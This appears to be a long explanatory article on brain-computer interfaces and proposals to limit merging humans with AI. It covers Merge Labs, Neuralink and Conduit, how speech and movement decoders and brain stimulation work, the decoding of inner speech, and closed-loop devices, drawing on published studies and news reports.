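# Limiting brain-computer interfaces between humans and AI: the technology, the arguments for a line, and the rules

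## What brain-computer interfaces are and what merging with AI means

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that passes information directly between the brain and a computer, bypassing the muscles and senses. Most existing BCIs are medical. They let people with paralysis move a cursor, steer a robotic arm or communicate, and now rely mostly on artificial intelligence to interpret the signals. Several companies also want to build interfaces that connect healthy people to AI systems. Some of their founders look forward to people eventually merging with AI, which means that a person and an AI would work as one agent and the person would experience the AI as part of themselves.

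Other people want a deliberate limit, a point beyond which nobody may join a human mind to an AI. Whether to set one is a hard question because, although hardly anyone defends connecting people against their will, the limit would also bind a competent adult who understands the risks and asks for the device anyway.

Most of the argument about limiting BCIs concerns devices that nobody has built yet. Only about one hundred people have an implanted BCI so far, according to Will Biederman, founder of the startup Bridge Neurotech, who is quoted in Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026). Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) gives a similar count, including at least twenty-one volunteers with a device from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company.

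### Reading, writing and the loop

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals, largely as brief electrical pulses. An electrode is a small conductor that picks up the electrical changes around it. It can also deliver current, which alters what nearby neurons do. People in the field call picking up signals "reading" and altering activity "stimulation" or "writing to the brain". Stimulation can also use magnetism, light or ultrasound. The term "writing" overstates what stimulation does, since changing the activity of a patch of tissue is far from inserting a sentence into someone's mind.

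Doctors implant invasive devices inside the skull or in a blood vessel of the brain. Non-invasive devices stay outside the head. Bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals before they reach outside sensors, so most companies have preferred to record right beside the neurons. This approach has drawbacks, which the journalist Ashlee Vance describes in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and surgeons usually place them in one area: the motor cortex, which controls movement, if the patient wants to move a cursor, or a speech area if the patient wants to talk. Placing electrodes deeper risks more tissue damage, and scarring weakens the signal over time.

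Ultrasound avoids some of these problems. High-frequency sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show the blood's speed and direction. Blood flow in the brain closely follows the activity of neurons, so a computer can infer that activity from the flow. The measurement is indirect, but it reaches centimetres into the brain, while the most advanced electrodes reach millimetres.

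Recordings from any type of sensor need a decoder, a program that turns recorded brain activity into words, movements or commands. Developers train it on recordings paired with what the person was doing at the time, such as the text they were writing, until it can predict the person's actions from the recordings.

A system that both reads and stimulates the brain can also run as a closed loop, without a person acting at each step. It records brain activity, an algorithm selects a stimulation, the device delivers it, and the algorithm adjusts the next one based on the result. The Shanghai company BCI SONICS (2026) says it aims to build a "Read–AI–Write" system that would observe the brain, interpret its signals, set the ultrasound accordingly and monitor the response. The medical uses it plans, beginning with a form of chronic pain, are all at the research stage, and the company leaves open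 whether such a system would give consistent results from one person to the next.

### From Licklider to Merge Labs

The idea of coupling brains to computers is older than any device that could do it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that within not too many years brains and machines would be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no brain had thought before. He had in mind a shared display surface on which a person and a computer could both draw and write, plus speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, rather than electrodes. In 1957 he had logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs. The coupling would be tight if a machine did that work fast enough to keep up with him, so that he could think with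 it as he would with a colleague.

Two of Licklider's assumptions are relevant to the present dispute. He assumed that humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses and make the final evaluation, "at least in the early years", with the computer clearly secondary. He also thought the partnership would be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking, and he allowed five years for developing symbiosis and fifteen for using it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

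Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. On January 28, 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and the company's robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. This was the first Neuralink implant in a person. In *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance describes the operation as an early step toward what Silicon Valley calls the Merge, when human and artificial intelligence become one. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued in 2017 that such a union would be safer for humanity than living beside a separate and more capable AI.

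According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), Altman's essay that year also claimed that the merge had already begun, through phones, social media and search engines. If he is right, the process has no obvious starting point, and anyone who wants to stop it partway has to explain why a further step differs from those already taken.

Altman now has a company in the field, Merge Labs, which launched publicly on January 15, 2026 with about $252 million in seed funding. OpenAI is the largest investor, according to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists six co-founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman in a personal capacity. It describes the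 company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI expects AI to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals. It will also help Merge Labs build the scientific models for this work, so it has a stake in both the AI and the interface to it.

Merge Labs plans to avoid electrodes. Its launch statement, quoted by Observer, proposes connecting with neurons through molecules, sending and receiving information by ultrasound and similar means, and keeping implants out of brain tissue. The molecules would be proteins inside the neurons that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. The founders would not tell Core Memory how the proteins would get there. Vance presumes they would use a gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. An early device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, and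 only a later one outside the head. Avoiding electrodes therefore does not yet make the method non-invasive, because a device on the dura is inside the skull and a person could not remove the changes to their neurons as they would a headset.

Most of the necessary technology does not exist in usable form. Blania expects the work to take many years, and Merge Labs describes its timescale as decades. In October 2026 Constantin described the company as still building its interface, and Infobae reported that it had not said publicly which clinical or commercial uses it intends. Bridge Neurotech grew out of the same non-profit laboratory and has a far smaller budget. By then it was enrolling healthy adults for its first human study of a wearable ultrasound reader.

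Merging also has advocates outside these companies. Ray Kurzweil, an AI scientist who has predicted for decades that humans and machines will merge, joined the startup Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he told its annual forum, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Subsense proposes to deliver magnetically controlled nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. The headset it showed at the forum was a non-working mock-up.

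### A ladder of coupling

"Merging" covers too much to argue about in one piece. Coupling is a more useful notion. It means how tightly a person's thinking and an AI system depend on each other, and it varies with the speed of the exchange, the direction in which information flows, how constantly the link runs and how easily the person can disconnect. Ordered roughly from loose to tight, the arrangements look like this:

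1. Typing to a chatbot. The person composes each message, reads each answer, and ends the exchange by closing the laptop.
2. A worn device that sends decoded intentions to an AI. The person no longer has to put a request into words, but can take the device off like a hat.
3. An implant that does the same. The signal is cleaner, and removing the hardware takes a surgeon.
4. An AI that also stimulates the brain. Information now flows both ways, and what comes back does not pass through the eyes or ears, so the person cannot look away from it.
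5. A permanent two-way link that the person feels as part of themselves. There are no longer separate occasions on which they use it.

The steps don't have to come in this order. Ultrasound can stimulate the brain through the skull, so an AI might one day send signals into the brain of someone who has never had surgery. Moving from a worn device to an implant mainly changes the medical risk and the signal quality, while adding stimulation changes what the AI can do to the person.

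*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes what gradually merging with AI might feel like to the person doing it. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher in the industry, wrote the essay in August 2026 to explain why she had joined Conduit eleven days earlier, and she calls its three scenes of the future "optimistic but highly plausible". Conduit is a San Francisco startup that trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. It plans to build a device for commanding AI by thought, which *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026) calls a "neural headband".

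In the scene for 2027, the narrator puts on the band and reviews work that an AI coding agent did overnight. The plot labels are confusing. Conduit's model detects the confusion, combines it with what it has learned about language and the narrator's usual requests, and produces a request to relabel the legend. It sends such requests automatically after each ten-second stretch of reading. Later, while making coffee, the narrator thinks briefly about lunch with a job candidate, and the agent starts updating a chart that might be useful there, without being asked. This device is only on the second rung and comes off in a moment, but it already makes having a thought hard to distinguish from giving an instruction.

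In Bashkansky's scenario, by 2030 AI companies train their models to take in Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, without first turning them into text. This lets the narrator send mental images and other things that are hard to describe, but it also removes the written message that a user could have checked. Bashkansky does not dwell on that loss. The narrator now rarely talks to an AI without the band because doing so is "annoying, honestly." Without it, the AI seems like a powerful alien that is anxious to help but unsure what its user wants. The band is as easy to take off as it was in 2027, but the wearer minds doing so more, and a rule that guaranteed only the physical means of disconnecting would not address that. Conduit has also started work on implants and on writing to the brain.

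The 2035 scene is close to the top of the ladder. The AI feels like a sixth sense and another limb, and answers arrive partly as flashes of intuition. The narrator can still switch it off, so the link is not strictly permanent, but stimulation has already changed the narrator's brain, making their own thinking faster even when the AI is off.

How seriously to take the dates depends on the decoder. Bashkansky reports that Conduit's decoding improves in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of recordings. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers, here the model's prediction and a numerical encoding of what the person actually wrote. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In symbols,

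similarity ≈ *a* + *b* · log(hours),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. On such a line every tenfold increase in data buys the same improvement, so going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 helps exactly as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did, at ten times the effort. That is why the company collects on an unusual scale. It had roughly 10,000 hours from thousands of people by December 2025, by its own count in Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*.

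The trend comes from a company researcher's account of the company's own models. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the trend must eventually flatten. Bashkansky accepts that noise sets a ceiling but holds that most kinds of recording are not yet near it. A similarity score also doesn't measure how often a decoded request is the one the wearer meant. Bashkansky argues that decoding need not be perfect, because a language model that knows the context can fill the gaps, much as a map corrects a noisy GPS signal. That is plausible, but the more the model fills in, the less of the resulting "thought" comes from the wearer.

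### What a line might mean

Proposals to limit brain-computer interfaces between humans and AI draw the line in different places. Some would ban implants that enhance a healthy person's abilities but allow those that restore lost ones. Others would let AI systems read from the brain but not write to it, or would allow both as long as the person can always disconnect. Still others would limit what an AI may do in the loop between brain and device, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change to the stimulation beyond a set range. These last limits would apply to medical devices as well.

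The choice among them matters in practice. A ban on enhancement implants would not affect anything in Bashkansky's 2027, because the headband is not an implant, and neither would a limit on stimulation. The ban would affect companies that plan to start with patients and eventually serve everyone, but it would be hard to apply to them. Norman, of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because the technologies that restore a lost function are the same ones that would later create new functions for people who want them.

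## How brain signals are read and turned into words and actions

Any connection between a person and an AI that is closer than typing needs a decoder, and a decoder always adds something to the signal it receives. The easiest way to see how much it adds is to follow one signal from start to finish, such as that of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used a speech implant for almost two years, mostly at home with no researcher present.

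### From an attempted word to text on a screen

The process begins when the man tries to speak. His motor cortex still sends commands to his lips, tongue and jaw, although the muscles barely respond, and the implant picks up those commands. Most of what he thinks without trying to say it never enters this process, with some exceptions described below.

Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes, each electrode 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. The equipment measures the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second, or about 7.7 million measurements a second in total.

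The software discards nearly all of this data. It filters out slow fluctuations, subtracts the noise that neighbouring electrodes share, and keeps two features per electrode: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts the pulses, and how strong the signal was in the frequency range where pulses occur. This leaves 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, 1/300 of the original volume. Nobody can recover from these numbers exactly when a pulse occurred or which of several neighbouring neurons produced it.

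The decoder is a neural network trained on the man's attempts to say sentences whose text the researchers knew. Every 80 milliseconds, it estimates the probability of each of the 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of English, and of silence. If "p" and "b" look alike in the recording, it passes both on as possibilities. The 39 categories don't include pitch or emphasis, so this step loses them. Because the brain's signals drift from day to day, the software keeps retraining the network in the background while he talks.

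A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the phonemes and are likely in English. Words appear on the screen as he speaks. When he stops, a larger language model re-ranks the candidate sentences, and after a typical wait of 1.8 seconds, a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read the top-ranked sentence aloud.

This last step corrects many errors, but it makes the remaining ones hard to spot. For example, the man rated the output "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". Some of those words are wrong, but a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

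*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the output of each stage of its decoder. Volunteers typed memorised Spanish sentences in a brain scanner. One meant to type "the benefit outweighs the risks" but typed "EL BEMEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESFOS", with two errors. From the brain recording, the first stage of the decoder produced "EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII". The second stage used the context of the whole sentence and produced "EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO". The language model turned this into flawless Spanish, removing the volunteer's own typing errors as well. Most users would want that correction, but it makes the accuracy of the final text a poor measure of how much of it came from the brain.

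Decoding movement takes fewer steps than decoding speech. The man with ALS also steered a cursor by imagining hand movements, which a decoder converted into a speed and a direction without a language model. Typing falls somewhere in between. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an experiment in which two people tried to move their paralysed fingers and an AI model predicted which keys they were aiming for. The faster typist reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

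### What different sensors can record

In general, the closer a sensor is to the neurons, the more detail it records and the greater the risk to its user. Lévy and colleagues write that implant surgery can cause bleeding in the brain and infection, and that keeping implants working for long periods is still difficult. Of the methods that record from outside the head, magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's tiny magnetic fields, performs best for language. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical precision as 5 to 10 millimetres.

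| Method | What it records | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Pulses from single neurons or small groups, in a few square millimetres of cortex | Brain surgery, with some damage to tissue |
| Surface grids | The summed activity of many neurons under each contact | Surgery to open the skull |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Summed activity through the vessel wall, only where a suitable vessel runs | A catheter procedure and a risk of clots, but no open brain surgery |
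| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp, weakened and blurred by bone and skin | Wearing a cap |
| MEG | Magnetic fields from the whole cortex, to the millisecond | Sitting still in a large scanner in a shielded room |
| Ultrasound | Blood flow, centimetres deep | Little or none if worn; surgery if the device sits under the skull |

Ultrasound tracks brain activity through blood flow, which lags behind the neurons by a second or more, while a speech decoder has to tell sounds apart every 80 milliseconds. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, and its idea of putting proteins into neurons is partly a way to get a more direct signal.

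Less detailed brain recordings can be as useful as more detailed ones. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review of the medical research, describes a surface grid that let a person with ALS give six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, and another implant that a patient used at home for about seven years. Synchron's Stentrode, which sits in a blood vessel, has worked for four people with severe paralysis from ALS, according to ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*. Scarring can silence penetrating electrodes, but not always quickly. In Card and colleagues' participant, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect pulses after 19 months.

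### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, some threads slipped out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes. The company changed how it processed the remaining signals and reported that his performance improved. Neuralink later reported that, after it made changes in response to the slipped threads, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and none had a serious adverse event related to the device, according to Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles the company's announcements. Neuralink is the only source for both figures.

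The number of participants grew from 12 in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, and to more than 30 by November. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a type of trial meant to supply the evidence for an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says the trial will test whether patients can control digital devices well enough to be more independent, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable.

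unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) gives the conditions for joining. Participants must be adults in the United States with ALS, have little or no use of their hands, have a reliable caregiver and expect to take part for about 24 months. The FDA has allowed a trial and nothing more. Neuralink would still have to apply for approval to sell the implant, and the review could take 12 to 18 months. If the company waits for its participants to finish, it could hardly start selling before the end of 2029, and then only to patients.

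### Speech, attempted and silent

Researchers usually score speech decoders by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the true sentence

When Card and colleagues asked their participant to repeat sentences from a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. His own conversations were harder to decode. Over 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute, he rated 53 per cent as entirely correct, corrected another 13 per cent himself and called 26 per cent mostly correct. About one sentence in twelve failed. He was a strict judge, and many of his "sentences" were several strung together. Even so, he had previously managed about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and with the implant he kept a full-time job. However, these results come from one person, and the system connects him by wires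 through his skull to a cart of computers that can't leave the house.

The hardware may be easier to shrink than to improve. Infosalus' *Avances en interfaces cerebro-computadora para pacientes con parálisis* (2026) reports that a team at Georgia Tech and Emory has a portable decoder that can run on an iPhone. It also reports that a completely locked-in person communicated independently for more than a year through an interface that decodes intended movement.

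Text-first systems like this one are awkward in conversation. Estado de Minas' *Implantes cerebrais abrem uma nova possibilidade para pacientes com ELA* (2026) describes earlier volunteers watching a sentence form on a monitor and then clicking to have the computer say it, by which time the other person may have moved on. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* also criticizes how the field reports its results. The implant developer points out that a decoder can reach a high number of words per minute by recording a long block of activity and analyzing it afterward, which doesn't help someone trying to talk.

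In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis announced results from decoders that turn brain signals directly into sound, without producing text first. Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* reports a delay of 10 milliseconds for a 46-year-old man with ALS. A 58-year-old woman, a trained singer who had lost her voice to the disease, sang a scale, so the motor cortex still carries the pitch information that a phoneme decoder discards. "This system, for the first time, is good enough," said Cindy Chestek, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan who was not involved, in remarks that Estado de Minas published in Portuguese. It is less certain how well listeners can understand the speech, because the figure of 94 per cent of words intelligible came from a reanalysis, and outside experts said the method still needed testing in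 real time. A decoder that responds in 10 milliseconds also can't use the end of a sentence to work out its beginning, so it loses much of the help that a language model provides.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) compares attempted speech with inner speech, in which someone only says the words in their head. In four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, inner speech produced much the same patterns there as attempted speech, but weaker. In one participant, a simple classifier choosing among seven words was right 98 per cent of the time for attempted speech and 73 per cent for inner speech. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time.

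Decoding whole imagined sentences also worked, though less well. The word error rate was between 14 and 33 per cent for three participants with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent for two participants with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The participants preferred inner speech because it was less tiring.

The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. In one test, a participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and reproduced it with a joystick. Electrodes in her speech area picked up the sequence, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They picked up no such signal when she memorised a single arrow, which needs no rehearsing, or a shape made of lines, which people tend to remember as a picture. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers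 the decoder produced rose as they counted. The decoder also detected more words when participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quote, than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech better than chance, so a device could reveal silent thoughts even if its makers never meant it to. Kunz and colleagues tried two remedies. The first uses a "motor intent" signal that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and it produced little output during imagined sentences, although they tested this only on recordings. The second is a mental password, a chosen keyword that the user must think before the system gives any output. In live tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75 per cent of the time.

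Both remedies limit the device's output. To detect the keyword, the software has to keep analysing the user's inner speech while the system is "locked", so the password does not change what is recorded.

### Reading language without surgery

The best recent results without surgery come from people typing in a MEG scanner. Lévy and colleagues' system got 32 per cent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which was trained on ten hours of recordings from each of nine volunteers and had a word error rate of 39 per cent. The best participant's rate was 22 per cent, based on the accuracy reported in The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount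 of data, a pattern Conduit also reports.

The decoder depends heavily on these volunteers' finger movements. Lévy and colleagues found that it tended to confuse neighbouring letters on the keyboard. Mantegna and colleagues see no clear way to extend typing decoders to patients who can't move their fingers, and consider open-vocabulary decoding of speech out of reach for current non-invasive systems. The wearable products that companies propose face a further difficulty, because a MEG scanner can't be worn like a headband.

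Some of the apparent progress in decoding heard speech has also turned out to come from word timing rather than brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) re-examined an influential method that cuts a three-second window out of the recording at the start of each word and then decodes a whole sentence's windows together. Because the windows overlap, a network can work out how long each word lasted and use duration alone to guess words such as "the", which is much shorter than most. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain data with an artificial signal that contained none, accuracy on the fifty most common words was 22.0 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent with the real recordings.

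They then decoded each word separately, which removes the shortcut, and scored candidate sentences roughly as follows:

score = evidence from the brain + *λ* · log *P*(sentence)

*P* is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence, and *λ* sets how much weight that probability gets. With *λ* at zero, so that only the brain data counted, 74.3 per cent of the words were wrong. The language model alone got 73.8 per cent wrong. Combining the two with *λ* at 0.5 cut the error to 36.6 per cent. Raising *λ* to 2 pushed it back up to 59.7 per cent, because the model's probabilities began to outweigh the brain data. Prompting the model to expect a patient's requests, rather than giving it a generic prompt, cut the error from 55.2 to 36.6 per cent.

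So the signal from the brain is real, and neither part does well without the other. But the test conditions made the task easier. The data came from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of audio. The vocabulary had 92 words, the system had five recordings of each word, and the researchers gave it the start time of every word. In November, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reported a further gain on data from the same project, with the correct word among the system's ten best guesses 64 per cent of the time. This is progress in ranking words someone has heard, but the system is still some way from writing down what a person wants to say.

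### When an AI shares the controls

Much as a language model completes sentences, an AI copilot for movement can work out what the user is trying to do and help them do it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested such a copilot with four people wearing EEG caps, including one who was paralysed from the waist down.

Their decoder had two parts, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A neural network extracted patterns from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, turned them into a steady direction and speed. Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, said in Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the copilot added to this decoder used its current output, the recent history of the movement, and "environmental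 context", such as a video feed.

In the first task, the participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The paralysed participant hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and the others 2.1 times as fast. In the second task, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to four marked places on a table. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot but couldn't finish without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

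The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) shows that software controlled much of the arm's movement. The participant steered the arm only horizontally. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and the marked places, and the software lowered the arm as it approached one. The arm automatically picked up an available block when it came within 2.54 centimetres, and released it in the same way near a free place. The participant chose where to move the arm, and the copilot inferred that he wanted to pick up the block there. Once, under an earlier version of the rule, the arm failed to pick up the right block and took a wrong one.

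Results were less impressive in single-block trials, which ended as soon as the arm put the block down anywhere. The paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. After screening, the researchers had also excluded two other people with paraplegia because their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough signals. The copilot still helped the paralysed man, but with four blocks on a table, it had few possible intentions to choose from. In a kitchen there would be many more, and so more ways to misidentify what the user wanted.

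### What decoders cannot do

No decoder described here can read arbitrary thoughts from a person who doesn't cooperate. Each needed training data, usually hours of it, from willing people. Kunz and colleagues could not get complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking even with electrodes inside the brain. They suggest decoding may only ever work for thoughts that already have a concrete verbal form, such as counting or recalling lyrics, since much private thought may never turn into words in the motor cortex.

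I would expect the second obstacle to last longer than the first.

The need for training data from each person is already shrinking. *Text Without Typing* reports that the median participant's word error rate fell from 66.5 to 47.8 per cent when Meta's researchers trained on data from all nine typists together instead of one at a time. Mantegna and colleagues' competition includes eight people for whom entrants get no training data. Neuralink now pre-trains its decoders on 50,000 hours of brain recordings.

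Someone without an implant can still refuse to enter a scanner, or spoil the recording by moving. None of these experiments involved a person who was trying to resist, so they don't measure how well resistance would work once a good recording existed. People who already have a speech implant are in a weaker position because they have supplied training data in order to talk. This includes the participants whose silent counting showed up in the decoder's output.

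## How machines stimulate the brain and close the loop

Researchers train a speech decoder on examples in which they know what the person was trying to say, but they have no equivalent examples for stimulation. If a doctor wants a paralysed hand to close around a cup, no one knows in advance which pattern of current would make it do so, and testing patterns means sending current into a living brain.

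Current is also imprecise because it spreads through the tissue around an electrode and excites thousands of neurons at once, including neighbours with different functions. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (Bryan, Jiang and Rao, 2022) describes further difficulties. The same pulse can have different effects at different moments, depending on what the circuit was already doing. Brains differ in structure and electrodes never sit in exactly the same place, so doctors can't simply copy settings from one patient to another. Scar tissue forms around the electrodes, and the brain adapts to the stimulation.

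The brain's adaptation to stimulation can outlast the pulses, so switching off a stimulator may not return the brain to its earlier state. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes an experiment in which a device stimulated one site in a monkey's motor cortex a few milliseconds after each time a neuron at another site fired. After two days, the output of the recorded neuron's site had shifted to resemble that of the stimulated site, probably because the connections between them had grown stronger. Researchers hope to use this effect to repair damage after a stroke.

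### What stimulation can do today

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), which doctors widely prescribe for Parkinson's disease, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and a generator sends electrical pulses to them. Most systems are open-loop, meaning the pulse pattern stays the same whatever the brain is doing. *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* reports that a study of 20 people with severe depression used 130 pulses a second, each lasting 90 millionths of a second, at 3.5 to 5 volts. At those settings, current flows just over 1 per cent of the time. The pulses encode no information, and the doctor can only turn them up or down.

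Twelve of the 20 patients had responded after six months. But two later, larger trials of DBS for depression ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and the control condition, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018), in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, argue that the trials failed because the doctors did not keep adjusting the stimulation until it produced a measurable response in the brain. That is plausible, but people who believe in a treatment tend to blame the way it was given when it fails.

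Cochlear implants carry far more information. A processor splits sound into frequency bands and assigns each band to an electrode in the inner ear, with up to about two dozen electrodes in all. Many users can follow speech this way, though music often sounds poor. The implant stimulates the auditory nerve, where neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring pitches, so engineers know roughly what each electrode should do. Electrodes in the brain lack this advantage.

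To find out what stimulating the brain's touch area feels like, researchers have to ask the patient. In one experiment that Rao reviews, a paralysed man controlled a robotic hand through electrodes in his motor cortex. The researchers already knew which electrodes in his touch area produced a feeling in which finger. They connected those electrodes to force sensors in the matching robotic fingers, so that a harder grip gave stronger pulses. With this feedback, he was better at gripping a foam object gently or firmly on request than with sight alone.

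Monkeys have also used brain stimulation to tell virtual objects apart. Researchers marked the rewarded object with 200 pulses a second and the others with 400, and the monkeys found the right one within about a second. They had learned an arbitrary code, and nobody knows whether the stimulation felt like texture. Each pulse also masked the neurons' own signals for 5 to 10 milliseconds, which is a practical problem for any two-way link, so the device had to alternate between 50 milliseconds of recording and 50 of stimulation.

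Neuralink's planned visual implant, Blindsight, would turn images from a camera on a pair of glasses into pulses in the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes and optic nerves. Elon Musk wrote on October 30, 2026 that the engineering was ready and that only regulatory approval remained, according to Tesla Mag's *Blindsight*. By November, Neuralink had not reported implanting the device in a person. In early December, Musk said the first implant would come "soon" but didn't name a date or a patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026).

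Musk's timetable deserves some caution, because in March 2025 he promised a first human implant by the end of that year. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* adds that the company has published results only from monkeys, one of which reacted to artificial visual stimuli two-thirds of the time. The FDA named Blindsight a "Breakthrough Device" in September 2024, which speeds up its review but doesn't authorise a human trial or a sale.

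Musk expects the first users to see something like Atari graphics, with sharper vision later and eventually infrared and ultraviolet. In 2024, University of Washington researchers doubted that cortical implants could give sharp vision, because stimulating through an electrode does not make the person see a pixel, according to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea* (2026). If they are right, adding electrodes won't sharpen the picture the way adding pixels sharpens a screen. Implants in the eye are further along. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp received clearance in July 2026 to sell one in Europe. However, an eye implant can't help someone whose optic nerve no longer works.

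### Closing the loop

A closed loop needs a rule that turns what the device records into what it delivers. Rao describes one that is simple enough to write out. Researchers trained two monkeys to control the firing rate of a single neuron in the motor cortex, temporarily paralysed the wrist, and let the neuron set the current to the muscle that bends it:

current in milliamps = 0.8 × (firing rate − 24), up to a maximum of 10

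The muscle received no current at a rate of 24 or below, and 4.8 milliamps at a rate of 30. A similar formula drove the opposing muscle when the rate fell below 12, and the monkeys learned to use both muscles to reach five targets. The current went to muscles rather than the brain, but the rule for a brain implant also needs a signal, a threshold, a dose and a ceiling. The researchers chose all the numbers in advance, and anyone can check them.

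NeuroPace's RNS System, an implant for epilepsy, applies the same idea inside the skull. Electrodes record from the surface of the brain, and software looks for changes in timing and frequency that mark the start of a seizure. When it finds them, the device stimulates the region where the seizure begins. A doctor programs the detector and the dose for each patient, but nobody approves individual pulses, because waiting for approval would delay them too long. The treatment usually makes seizures less frequent without ending them.

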